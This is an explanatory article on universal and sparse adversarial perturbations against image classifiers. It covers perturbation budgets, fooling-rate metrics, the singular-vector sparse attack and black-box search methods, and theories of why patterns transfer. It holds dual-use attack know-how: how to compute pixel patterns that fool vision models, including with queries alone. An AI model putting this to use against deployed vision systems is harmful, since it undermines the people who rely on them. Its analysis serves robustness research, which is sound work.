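# What universal attacks on image classifiers imply for building and deploying robust vision systems

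## What universal and sparse attacks are, and how their success is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's output on most of the images it is applied to. An attacker can prepare the pattern once and use it on images taken later. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) first described such patterns, using small changes spread over the whole image. A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels, possibly by a large amount, and a perturbation can be both universal and sparse.

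### The classifier and the attack

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and picks one label for it from a fixed list. A 224×224 colour image has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the program receives a list of 150,528 numbers. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

Modern classifiers are neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and the label is the class with the highest value (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Training adjusts the weights on many labelled images until the network labels them correctly. Research in this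 field often uses two public image collections. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 32×32-pixel images in 10 classes.

An image classifier can give different labels to two images that look identical to a person. In the standard example, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern to the photograph changes the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

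Zhang and Li also give a toy classifier small enough to check by hand. It has ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the weighted inputs. In their example the sum s is −3, which the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns into a probability of about 5% for class 1. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the sum adds 5 in total. The sum becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%, although no single input moved far.

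A large change to a single input can have the same effect. The ninth input in the example is 5 and its weight is −1, so it takes 5 off the sum. Setting it to 0 and leaving the other nine inputs unchanged again brings the sum to 2. The arithmetic is only an analogy, since a deep network is not a single weighted sum, but it shows the difference between a dense perturbation (many small changes) and a sparse one (few large changes).

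### How large a change the attacker may make

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The perturbation budget is the limit on what the attacker can change. Without a budget, testing an attack would be pointless, because the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label.

Write e for the perturbation, a list of numbers e₁, e₂ and so on, one for each value in the image. Researchers measure its size in four main ways, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas side by side:

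- l-infinity is the largest change to any single value: ‖e‖∞ = maxᵢ |eᵢ|.
- l2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: ‖e‖₂ = √(Σ eᵢ²).
- l1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes: ‖e‖₁ = Σ |eᵢ|.
- l0 is the number of values that change at all: ‖e‖₀ = the number of i for which eᵢ ≠ 0.

The two changes to the toy classifier have the same effect on its output and quite different sizes:

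| Measure | Ten inputs move by 0.5 each | One input moves by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 5 |
| l2 | 1.58 | 5 |
| l1 | 5 | 5 |
| l0 | 10 | 1 |

A classifier that withstood every change with l-infinity of at most 0.5 could still fail on a change to one input value that far exceeds this budget. The reverse is also possible, so any claim of robustness applies only to a particular budget.

The l0 measure is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation doubles the other three measures but leaves l0 unchanged. For colour images, it can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, so 20 changed pixels can mean up to 60 changed values. Averaging two allowed perturbations can also break the budget, because the average of two perturbations that each change 20 pixels may change 40. *Propose with the Gradient,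 Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives this as one reason why sparse attacks are hard to evaluate. Another is that a full change to a pixel is a large step, so the slope of the model's output at the original image can be a poor guide to the output after the change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed an l-infinity change of up to 10 on the 0–255 scale, or an l2 change of up to 2,000. The average ImageNet image has an l2 size of about 50,000, so each limit is roughly 4% of an image's size by the same measure. *Mind the box* (2021) uses l1 budgets of 8 and 12 on CIFAR-10. If values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 12 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

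For sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports its main results at 20 changed pixels, about 2% of the image's 1,024. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) allows its sparse universal pattern to change 5% of the pixels, which is 2,509 of the 50,176 in a 224×224 image. Those pixels look like coloured specks when scattered over the image, but would fill a square about 50 pixels on a side if packed together. A sparse perturbation whose pixels form one connected region like that is a patch.

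The budgets reflect different assumptions about what makes an attack valid. A small l-infinity budget is meant to keep the perturbation nearly invisible. A sparse perturbation can be clearly visible, and the only assumption is that a person would still recognise the object. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception exactly, and this limitation applies to all four budgets.

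### One pattern for every image

Most attacks run a new search for each image. *SparseFool* (2018), for example, is sparse but not universal, because it computes a new set of pixels to change for every image. To do this, the attacker needs the image, the model or a stand-in for it, and time to run the search. In a universal attack, the attacker computes a single pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each image.

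Formally, let f(x) be the label that the classifier f gives to image x, and let μ be the distribution from which images come (photographs of everyday objects, say). A perturbation e is universal within a budget ξ if

‖e‖ ≤ ξ and P[f(x + e) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ.

Here δ is the maximum share of images whose predicted label may stay the same. With δ = 0.2, the pattern must change the label on at least 80% of images. The condition compares the classifier's prediction after the change with its prediction before, and does not use the true label. Because the probability is taken over images in general, a fair test needs images that were not used to compute e.

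A universal attacker chooses the perturbation e before the image is known, while a per-image attacker chooses it afterwards, to suit that image. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) therefore attaches a subscript x to the per-image perturbation in its fooling-rate formula. With the same budget, a per-image attacker always does at least as well as a universal one, because he can use the universal pattern too. A classifier may therefore resist every universal pattern within a budget and still be fooled on every image by a perturbation chosen for that image.

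The existence of universal patterns came as a surprise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs from 10,000 ImageNet training images, starting from a pattern of zeros. For each image whose label the current pattern does not change, their algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and brings the result back within the budget. It goes through the images several times and stops when the pattern changes the labels of the desired share of them.

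They then tested the patterns on 50,000 other images. With an l-infinity budget of 10, the share of images whose label changed ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. On CaffeNet, another of the six networks, a universal pattern with an l2 size of 2,000 fooled 85% of the images, while random noise of the same size fooled only 10%. A pattern computed from just 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled more than 30% of unseen images on GoogLeNet.

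All six networks are now old, so these figures don't predict how current models would perform. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes two successors to the method. One uses a stronger per-image attack in the inner step, and the other doesn't need any particular image data.

### What the attacker knows and wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the output. Anyone who downloads a public model has this access. Testers also use white-box attacks on models they keep secret, to learn about the worst case.

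In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the system's output. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can use small changes in them to guide the search. If it returns only a label, the search is harder but still feasible. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent label-only methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

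An attacker without access to the target can train or download a substitute model, often called a surrogate, compute a perturbation on it with full white-box access, and use that perturbation against the target. This works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on a model it wasn't computed on. In the 2016 experiments, the perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the five other networks.

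Those networks, however, all learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a real attacker may not know what data or labels the target uses. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most of the published transfer tests they examined share this weakness. They collected their own images from the web, trained small two-class surrogates on them, and attacked independent targets. The targets' average accuracy fell by 10.66% to 20.51%, depending on the design of the program that generated the perturbations. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2016, because the surrogates were weak and the measure was different. Still, a transfer figure from models with shared training data is best read as an upper estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

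An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. This is different from having access to the weights, although Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box. Tests without adaptive attacks can miss a defence's weaknesses, as happened with defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s. Distillation cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then studied why those attacks failed, built better ones, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried.

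A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any label other than the original. The definition of a universal perturbation above and the success measures that follow are untargeted.

### Three measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. Papers describe an attack's effect on it with three different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

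The fooling rate is the share of all images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added. It requires no true labels, so an attacker can calculate it on any pile of photographs. The attack success rate looks only at images that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with, and gives the share of those that become wrong. For N images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

fooling rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ + e) ≠ f(xᵢ)) / N

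attack success rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ + e) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

To measure robust accuracy, the tester simulates a stronger attacker by attacking each image separately within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack.

This example uses ten invented images. The last column shows whether a separate attack on each image, within the same budget as the universal pattern, can change a correct label to a wrong one.

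| Image | True class | Label, unaltered | Label with universal pattern | Separate attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | bird | yes |
| 2 | cat | cat | bird | yes |
| 3 | dog | dog | bird | yes |
| 4 | ship | ship | bird | yes |
| 5 | truck | truck | bird | yes |
| 6 | frog | frog | frog | yes |
| 7 | horse | horse | horse | yes |
| 8 | deer | deer | deer | no |
| 9 | dog | cat | bird | already wrong |
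| 10 | bird | frog | bird | already wrong |

Clean accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The universal pattern changes the predicted labels of seven images (1 to 5, 9 and 10), so the fooling rate is 70%. Of the eight images classified correctly at first, five are misclassified under the pattern, so the attack success rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. Only image 8 is classified correctly both at first and under a separate attack, so robust accuracy is 10%.

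In image 10, the pattern corrects the classifier's mistake, which still counts as a success for the attacker under the fooling rate. This can happen with real attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal patterns push most images towards a few dominant labels, and those labels will be correct for some images. The gap between the fooling rate and the attack success rate tends to be wide when the classifier makes many mistakes without the attack or when the attack is weak. Kuvshinova and colleagues report a fooling rate of 37.09% and an attack success rate of 29.66% for the same pattern on the EfficientNet-B0 network.

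Robust accuracy also can't be calculated by subtracting the fooling rate from 100%. In the example, that would give 30%, three times the real figure. Even accuracy under the universal pattern, 40% here, overstates robust accuracy, because images 6 and 7 withstand this pattern but fail under attacks made for them.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an image counts as safe whenever the tester's attack fails, even though a better attack might have succeeded. The bound can be loose, as it is for two models that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines, both trained to resist sparse perturbations. Sparse PGD, a white-box attack, leaves 75% to 84% of the test images unbroken, while a random search that uses only the models' outputs leaves 35% to 61%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack produced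 it.

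## How one sparse pattern is computed, and how often it fooled the models tested

Kuvshinova and colleagues compute their sparse pattern from a model's weights and 256 unlabelled images. Their method takes most of its mathematics from an older method for computing dense patterns and adds a limit on the number of pixels that may change.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) searched for the pattern that most changes the output of one hidden layer, a layer between the input and the final scores. They assumed that a large change at that layer would carry through the later layers and change the predicted label in most cases. Their calculation doesn't use the label, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their pattern from changes that alter it.

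Let l(x) be the list of numbers that the layer outputs for image x. For a small perturbation e,

l(x + e) − l(x) ≈ J(x)e

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output of the layer and one column per input value. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input value. Multiplying J(x) by e gives the approximate change in all the outputs. The approximation treats the layer as linear near x, which is reasonable only while e is small.

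The method then searches for the e that maximizes the sum of ‖J(x)e‖_q^q over a batch of images, with no entry of e larger than 1 in absolute value. The choice of q sets how the change in the layer is measured. With q = 1 the method adds the sizes of all the changes, with q = 2 it uses the squared straight-line distance, and with a large q the biggest single change dominates. The solution is called a (p,q)-singular vector, where p is the norm that limits e, here l-infinity. Summing over a batch makes the pattern universal, because a direction that moves the layer for only one image adds little to the total.

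The Jacobian J is too big to store, at roughly 30 terabytes for one early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images. But the search only requires multiplying by J and by its transpose Jᵀ (the same table with rows and columns swapped), and standard deep-learning software can do both without building the table. Khrulkov and Oseledets alternate the two multiplications in a procedure called the power method. Multiplying the current pattern by J gives the layer's response. Multiplying that response, suitably weighted, by Jᵀ shows which input values contribute to it and in which direction. The next pattern sets every input value to +1 or −1 to match that direction. About 60 rounds were enough in their tests.

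The patterns were fitted on 64 ImageNet images, scaled to an l-infinity norm of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and tested on 50,000 images. With the best layer for each network, the fooling rate was 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. A pattern fitted on only 16 images still fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the test images.

The size of the disturbance to a layer was only a rough guide to the fooling rate. A pattern computed on an early pooling layer of VGG-19 had a singular value (the size of the layer's response) of 785 and fooled 60% of images, while one from a later layer had a singular value of 3,063 and fooled 52%. Layers near the input generally gave better patterns, so an attacker has to try several layers and measure the result.

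### An example with three pixels

Take an image of three grey pixels and a layer with two outputs, with this Jacobian:

J = [[3, 2, −1], [0, 2, 2]]

The top row means that adding one unit to the first pixel raises the first output by 3, adding one to the second raises it by 2, and adding one to the third lowers it by 1. In this example, each pixel can change by at most 1 in either direction, and the l2 norm measures the change in the output. The table gives some of the possible patterns.

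| Pattern | Change in the two outputs | l2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (4, 4) | 5.66 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (5, 2) | 5.39 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (4, −2) | 4.47 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |

The best dense pattern is (1, 1, −1), which moves the output by 6. If only two pixels may change, the best pattern is (1, 1, 0), which moves it by about 5.39, roughly a tenth less.

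But a dense attack normally has to stay faint. If each pixel may change by only 10/255 of its range, the best dense pattern moves the output by 6 × 10/255, or about 0.24. The two-pixel pattern at full strength moves it about 23 times as far. The published comparison of sparse and dense attacks has the same difference in allowed strength.

### Keeping only the k strongest entries

Kuvshinova and colleagues keep the objective and add the condition ‖e‖₀ ≤ k. This makes the problem much harder. There are more than 10^4,000 ways to choose 2,509 pixels out of 50,176, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore look for a good pattern, with no promise that it is the best one:

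1. Start from a random pattern e.
2. For each fitting image, compute the layer's response J(x)e. Replace each number y in it by sign(y)|y|^(q−1).
3. Multiply the result by J(x)ᵀ and add up over all the images. This gives a list d with one number per input value, showing how strongly that value affects the total response.
4. Keep the k entries of d that are largest in size and set the others to zero.
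5. Replace each remaining entry by +1 or −1, according to its sign, and go back to step 2.

The sparse method adds step 4 to the dense method. With the response held fixed, changing input value j by at most 1 contributes at most |dⱼ|, so choosing the k entries with the largest |dⱼ| gives the largest possible total. But this choice is best only for the current response, and a series of such choices can end in a poor pattern.

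For instance, suppose that only one pixel may change in the three-pixel example, and the search starts from (0, 1, 0). Then Je = (2, 2) and d = (6, 8, 2). The second entry of d is the largest, so the search stays at (0, 1, 0), with an effect of 2.83, even though changing only the first pixel would have an effect of 3.

If k falls gradually, the search begins with k = 3, and the same starting point leads to (1, 1, 1). With k = 2, the new list is d = (12, 16, 4), which leads to (1, 1, 0). With k = 1, the list is d = (15, 14, −1), so the search keeps the first pixel and ends at (1, 0, 0), the best answer. The preprint's algorithm lowers k in stages for this reason. The known guarantee for this kind of search covers only a narrow range of starting points, and Kuvshinova and colleagues call the gradual reduction a heuristic and list it among their method's limitations.

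The algorithm can also select blocks of 4×4 or 8×8 pixels instead of single pixels. The blocks are scattered over the image, so the pattern is still not a patch. The preprint is not entirely clear about whether k counts pixels or separate colour values, but either way the pattern changes at most about 5% of the pixels.

At test time, the pattern can change pixel values by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then clips the results to that range, so adding 1 to any value gives 1 and subtracting 1 gives 0. In effect, the attack paints fixed dots of saturated colour over the photograph.

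### What the experiment covered

Kuvshinova and colleagues used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They fitted each pattern on 256 images, chose the layer to attack, the value of q and the block size using another 5,000, and measured the fooling rate on the rest.

The attack needed more than the 256 images. Choosing its settings also required the 5,000 extra images, and the full search over nine models took 765 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, or about 85 hours per model. An attacker who already knows which layer to use would need much less.

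Seven of the nine models in the main comparison are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other two, ViT and DeiT, are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and process them as a sequence. All nine were standard pretrained models without adversarial training, so the results don't show how the attack performs against a model trained to resist it.

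The table gives the results on the test images as percentages. "Dense, layer" is the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets. "Dense, loss" uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, to adjust a dense pattern so that it raises the model's classification error.

| Model | Sparse: fooling rate | Sparse: attack success rate | Dense, layer: fooling rate | Dense, loss: fooling rate |
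|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 35.9 | 15.1 |
| ResNet101 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 50.1 | 17.2 |
| Wide ResNet101 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 34.3 | 15.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| ViT base | 52.5 | 46.8 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| DeiT base | 43.4 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 19.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |

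In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Kuvshinova and colleagues report that the attack has an average fooling rate above 50% when it changes 5% of the pixels. The average for the nine models in the preprint is 67%, but the results varied widely. Five convolutional networks changed their label on at least 85% of the images, while the other four models did so on 15% to 53%. EfficientNetB3 was among those four, and its label changed on well under half of the images.

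### Why the models differed so much

Kuvshinova and colleagues call EfficientNet the most robust of the architectures they tested, and suggest that its design limits the flow of gradients (the slopes that the attack relies on). They don't test this explanation. If it is right, it weakens the claim of robustness, because a model with uninformative gradients may just be hard to attack with gradients. One of their own results is consistent with this, since a pattern computed on DeiT fooled EfficientNetB0 on 40.6% of images, while the pattern computed on EfficientNetB0 itself fooled it on 37.1%. The 37.1% figure therefore understates how often changing 5% of the pixels can fool that model.

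In the pattern computed on ViT, the dots form a nearly regular grid along the borders between the patches that ViT divides the image into. In the patterns computed on most of the other networks, the dots are spread evenly, while those for the EfficientNets look more like white noise.

On every model, including VGG-19, the sparse attack worked best at q = 1, which measures the total change across the layer's outputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets had earlier found that larger values of q worked better on VGG-19, up to about 5. Kuvshinova and colleagues observe that the dots are spread more evenly across the image at q = 1 and so reach more of the regions the model's filters respond to.

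The effect of grouping the changed pixels into blocks varied widely by model. The three ResNets were slightly more vulnerable to 4×4 blocks than to single pixels, with the fooling rate on ResNet152 rising from 89.5% to 94.8%. On ViT it fell from 52.5% to 15.4%. InceptionV3's results were odd, at 85.0% for single pixels, 22.4% for 4×4 blocks and 77.7% for 8×8 blocks. The comparison kept the other settings at the values that suited each model's best block size, so searching again for each block size might raise the lower figures. Still, the success of scattered dots on a transformer is weak evidence of how well a compact patch of the same area would do.

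### Whether sparse patterns are better than dense ones

Kuvshinova and colleagues describe the sparse attack as "significantly superior to dense attacks", but the fooling rates support that only for the perturbation limits they used. They limited the dense patterns to 10/255 per colour value and let the sparse one use the full range.

If both had the same limit per value, the best dense pattern would do at least as well as the best sparse one, because a dense search also covers patterns that are mostly zeros. In the three-pixel example, the dense optimum is 6 and the sparse optimum is 5.39. The sparse attack makes up for changing fewer pixels by changing each of them much more.

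The table below gives sizes calculated for a 224×224 colour image. The sparse rows assume that all three colour values of each changed pixel shift by the full range, so they are upper limits, and clipping makes the actual changes smaller. The last row is for changing 0.27% of pixels, the point at which the sparse attack on ResNet152 roughly equals the dense one.

| Pattern | Pixels changed | l-infinity | l1 | l2 |
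|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10/255 | 50,176 | 0.039 | 5,903 | 15 |
| Sparse, 5% of pixels | 2,509 | 1 | 7,527 | 87 |
| Sparse, 0.27% of pixels | 135 | 1 | 406 | 20 |

A sparse pattern that changes 5% of the pixels may be larger than the dense one by every measure except the number of pixels changed. Its l2 norm can be nearly six times as large, so a higher fooling rate is unsurprising.

The pixel counts at which the two attacks fool a model equally often are more informative. Kuvshinova and colleagues give them for four models: 0.27% of the pixels for ResNet152, 0.37% for ResNet101, 0.5% for DenseNet161 and 0.56% for InceptionV3. For the three models with 224×224 inputs, that is about 135 to 250 pixels. At that count on ResNet152, the sparse pattern's l2 size is at most about a third larger than the dense pattern's and its l1 size is far smaller, so the sparse attack does look efficient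 here. The preprint gives no such figures for the transformers or the EfficientNets. Published numbers therefore support the journal abstract's statement, that less than 1% of the pixels is enough to match dense baselines, only for convolutional networks that are easy to fool.

The dense baselines were also weak. At the same l-infinity limit, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had fooled a ResNet-152 on 84.0% of the validation images with a pattern fitted on 10,000 images. In the newer comparison, the dense baseline for that architecture reached 35.9% with 256 images. Against the older result, the sparse pattern's lead shrinks from 59 percentage points to 11. The two tests used different fitting data and possibly different trained weights, so the 11-point lead doesn't come from a controlled comparison either. Kuvshinova and colleagues acknowledge that the loss-based attack needs more images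 than there are classes to work well, and they used 256 images for 1,000 classes.

They also tried a third dense attack, which disturbs a hidden layer without the linear approximation. It reached between 28% and 30% on ViT, depending on which of two tables in the preprint is used, compared with 26.0% for the layer-based dense pattern. At least for this model, that contradicts their remark that the third attack falls short of the layer-based method.

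The budgets are still defensible, because a dense pattern at full strength would destroy the image, while a person can still recognise most objects through scattered dots that cover 5% of it. Kuvshinova and colleagues give this reason for allowing larger changes, and they support it with example pictures but no test on human viewers. The experiment gives good evidence that a few strong changes are enough to fool ordinary convolutional networks, but no evidence that sparsity itself makes an attack stronger.

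Changing a pixel to full brightness also takes it outside the range where the linear approximation holds. The fooling rates are still valid because they were measured on the real networks. But the calculation can't show that the pattern is close to the strongest one possible when 5% of the pixels are changed.

### Searching without the model's weights

Sparse universal patterns can also be found without gradients. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability for Deep Image Classifiers* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) describes DEceit, a method that needs only the labels a model returns. It represents each changed pixel by five numbers, two for its position and three for its change in colour. A ten-pixel pattern is therefore a list of 50 numbers, and a list of that length can't change more than ten pixels.

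DEceit keeps a population of 50 such lists and improves them over 50 rounds. To make a new candidate, it takes one list from the population, adds a multiple of the difference between two others, and averages the result with the list it may replace. The candidate replaces that list if it changes at least as many labels. Each comparison uses 20,000 training images, so a full run needs around 50 million classifications. That is practical on the attacker's own copy of a model, but hardly practical against a paid or monitored service.

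Ghosh and colleagues tested the patterns on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and report the median of 11 runs:

| Pixels changed | Largest change per value (0–255) | Fooling rate, VGG16 | Fooling rate, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 46.8% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 30 | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65.7% | 59.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| 50,176 | 10 | 84.0% | 83.0% |

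Most rows differ in both the number of pixels changed and the allowed change per value, which shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Only the last three rows have the same limit on that change. Among them, the fooling rate rises with the number of pixels, as expected, because being allowed to change more pixels gives the attacker strictly more freedom. Position also matters, since ten pixels with optimised positions and colours fooled VGG16 more often than 200 pixels at random positions with optimised colours.

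The ten-pixel figures are hard to reconcile with those for the singular-vector attack. On InceptionV3, DEceit reports a 44.2% fooling rate from changing ten pixels by at most half the range. Kuvshinova and colleagues needed about 500 pixels at full range to match a fooling rate of 27.9% on the same architecture. DEceit had far more images to learn from and could place each pixel freely, and the trained weights or image preparation may also have differed. Even so, the fiftyfold gap in pixel count is large enough that the ten-pixel result needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

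*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses random search, which is simpler still. It starts with k random pixels set to random extreme colours. At each step it moves some of the pixels, gives the new ones random colours, and submits the altered image to the model. It keeps the change only if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour. The steps start large and get smaller. The method needs the model's confidence scores, whereas DEceit can work with labels alone.

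Sparse-RS was also tested by attacking each image separately, changing 50 pixels (0.1% of the total) with at most 10,000 queries per image. Under this attack, a VGG network misclassified 98.2% of the test images and a ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%, including images they misclassified without any attack. The best white-box attack with the same pixel limit reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Random search outperformed gradients here too, which is another reason to treat the fooling rates of the singular-vector attack as a minimum.

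The results also show that an attacker can do more when he sees the image first. On ResNet101, a different but related network, the universal pattern had to change about 185 pixels to reach a fooling rate of 50%.

Croce and colleagues also used their search to make universal patches of 50×50 pixels. Such a patch has about the same area as the scattered pattern, but the attack is harder because it is targeted and the patch has to work at random positions in images not used to compute it. The search scores each candidate patch on a batch of 30 training images and draws new images and positions every 10,000 queries, up to a total of 100,000 queries.

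With the two best variants of the search, the patches had an average success rate of about 71% to 73% on a VGG network across ten target classes. Patches computed with gradients on a ResNet succeeded on the VGG network in no more than 3.3% of cases. Black-box methods that estimate the gradient from queries succeeded in 35% to 46%. Together with the DEceit results, these figures show that an attacker who can send a model enough queries can compute a universal sparse pattern for it even if its weights are secret.

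## Why one pattern works on most images and on other models

Kuvshinova and colleagues fitted each pattern on 256 images, but it changed the labels of thousands of others, often on networks that were not used to find it. An explanation has to cover both the unseen images and the other networks. Researchers have proposed that the decision boundaries around different images face the same way, that early layers amplify the same input directions for every image, and that the pattern acts as a feature strong enough to outweigh the photograph. Many classifiers may also fail on any photograph covered with bright dots, whether or not the dots were optimised. Several of these explanations could be true together, but they suggest different remedies.

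### Boundaries that face the same way

A decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where the predicted label changes. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a step that moved one image across would do little to move another across.

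Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed the network CaffeNet's label for each of many images. They scaled these perturbations to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how many independent directions are needed to describe the columns. These values fell much faster than they do for random columns, so a few directions account for most of the perturbations.

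They then picked a random perturbation from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions, out of more than 150,000, and added it to images they had not used before. It fooled nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the universal pattern, both of the same l2 size. Restricting the noise to the shared directions therefore raised the fooling rate by about 28 percentage points, and optimisation raised it by about another 47.

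*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, by Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), reports a similar test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A random perturbation from the five strongest directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images. The same procedure fooled an adversarially trained network on 1.7% of images, and the singular values fell more slowly.

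Gupta and colleagues also built perturbations from a network's weights alone. They removed the non-linear functions and replaced the max-pooling layers with averaging, which turns the network into one matrix with a row of weights per class. Each class's pattern lowers that class's score and raises the average score of the others. With a limit of 10/255 per value, these patterns fooled five ImageNet networks on 34% to 52% of images, compared with the 8% to 10% that Gupta and colleagues reported for random perturbations. The attacker has to know the true class to choose the right pattern, so these patterns are universal only within a class. But because the calculation uses no images, it could hardly work if the useful directions were different for every image.

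If shared directions are the cause, a defence has to remove them, and training on a few known patterns is unlikely to be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the network VGG-F on images carrying any of ten precomputed patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round. Five patterns they computed for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another, so an attacker has many patterns to choose from. Adversarial training gave a more encouraging result, but on handwritten digits, which are a far easier problem than photographs.

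### Early layers that respond alike to every image

The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same filters to every image. Its output before the non-linear function is linear in the pixels, so its Jacobian is the same for all images. A pattern that changes this output strongly for one image changes it just as strongly for any other, apart from the effect of clipping. Deeper in the network, the non-linear functions switch different units on and off for different images, so the Jacobian varies more.

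As expected, the best universal patterns mostly come from attacking layers near the input. Kuvshinova and colleagues plotted the fooling rate against the depth of the attacked layer and found that lower layers were more effective. In both vision transformers, the best layer to attack was the first transformer block. But in Wide ResNet101, the best layer was in the third of its four groups of blocks.

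This account explains transfer to new images better than transfer between models. The dots in ViT's pattern follow ViT's tile borders. ResNet101 has no tiles, yet ViT's pattern changed 98.3% of its labels, more than the 94.6% changed by ResNet101's own pattern. On DeiT, which does use tiles, ViT's pattern changed only 32.8%. Similar early processing evidently does not determine whether a sparse pattern transfers.

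If early layers are the weak point, the natural remedies are to filter the image before it reaches them or redesign them so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate their output.

### The pattern as a feature that outweighs the image

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) argues that the photograph acts as noise on top of a universal perturbation, although people usually think of the perturbation as the noise.

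Their evidence comes from logits, the scores a network gives each class before softmax. They feed the network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and get 1,000 scores for each. They then measure how closely the scores for the sum follow the scores for each part, using the Pearson correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

To test whether this correlation measure is meaningful, researchers added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. The network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs in 445 pairs, and in 96% of those cases the label matched the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

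The scores for an image with Gaussian noise (independent random changes to every value) at a standard deviation of 0.1 had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean image. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", that correlation fell close to 0, and the scores correlated with those for the perturbation instead. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. Perturbations made for a single image had little correlation with the final scores on their own, so they seem to work only in combination with that image.

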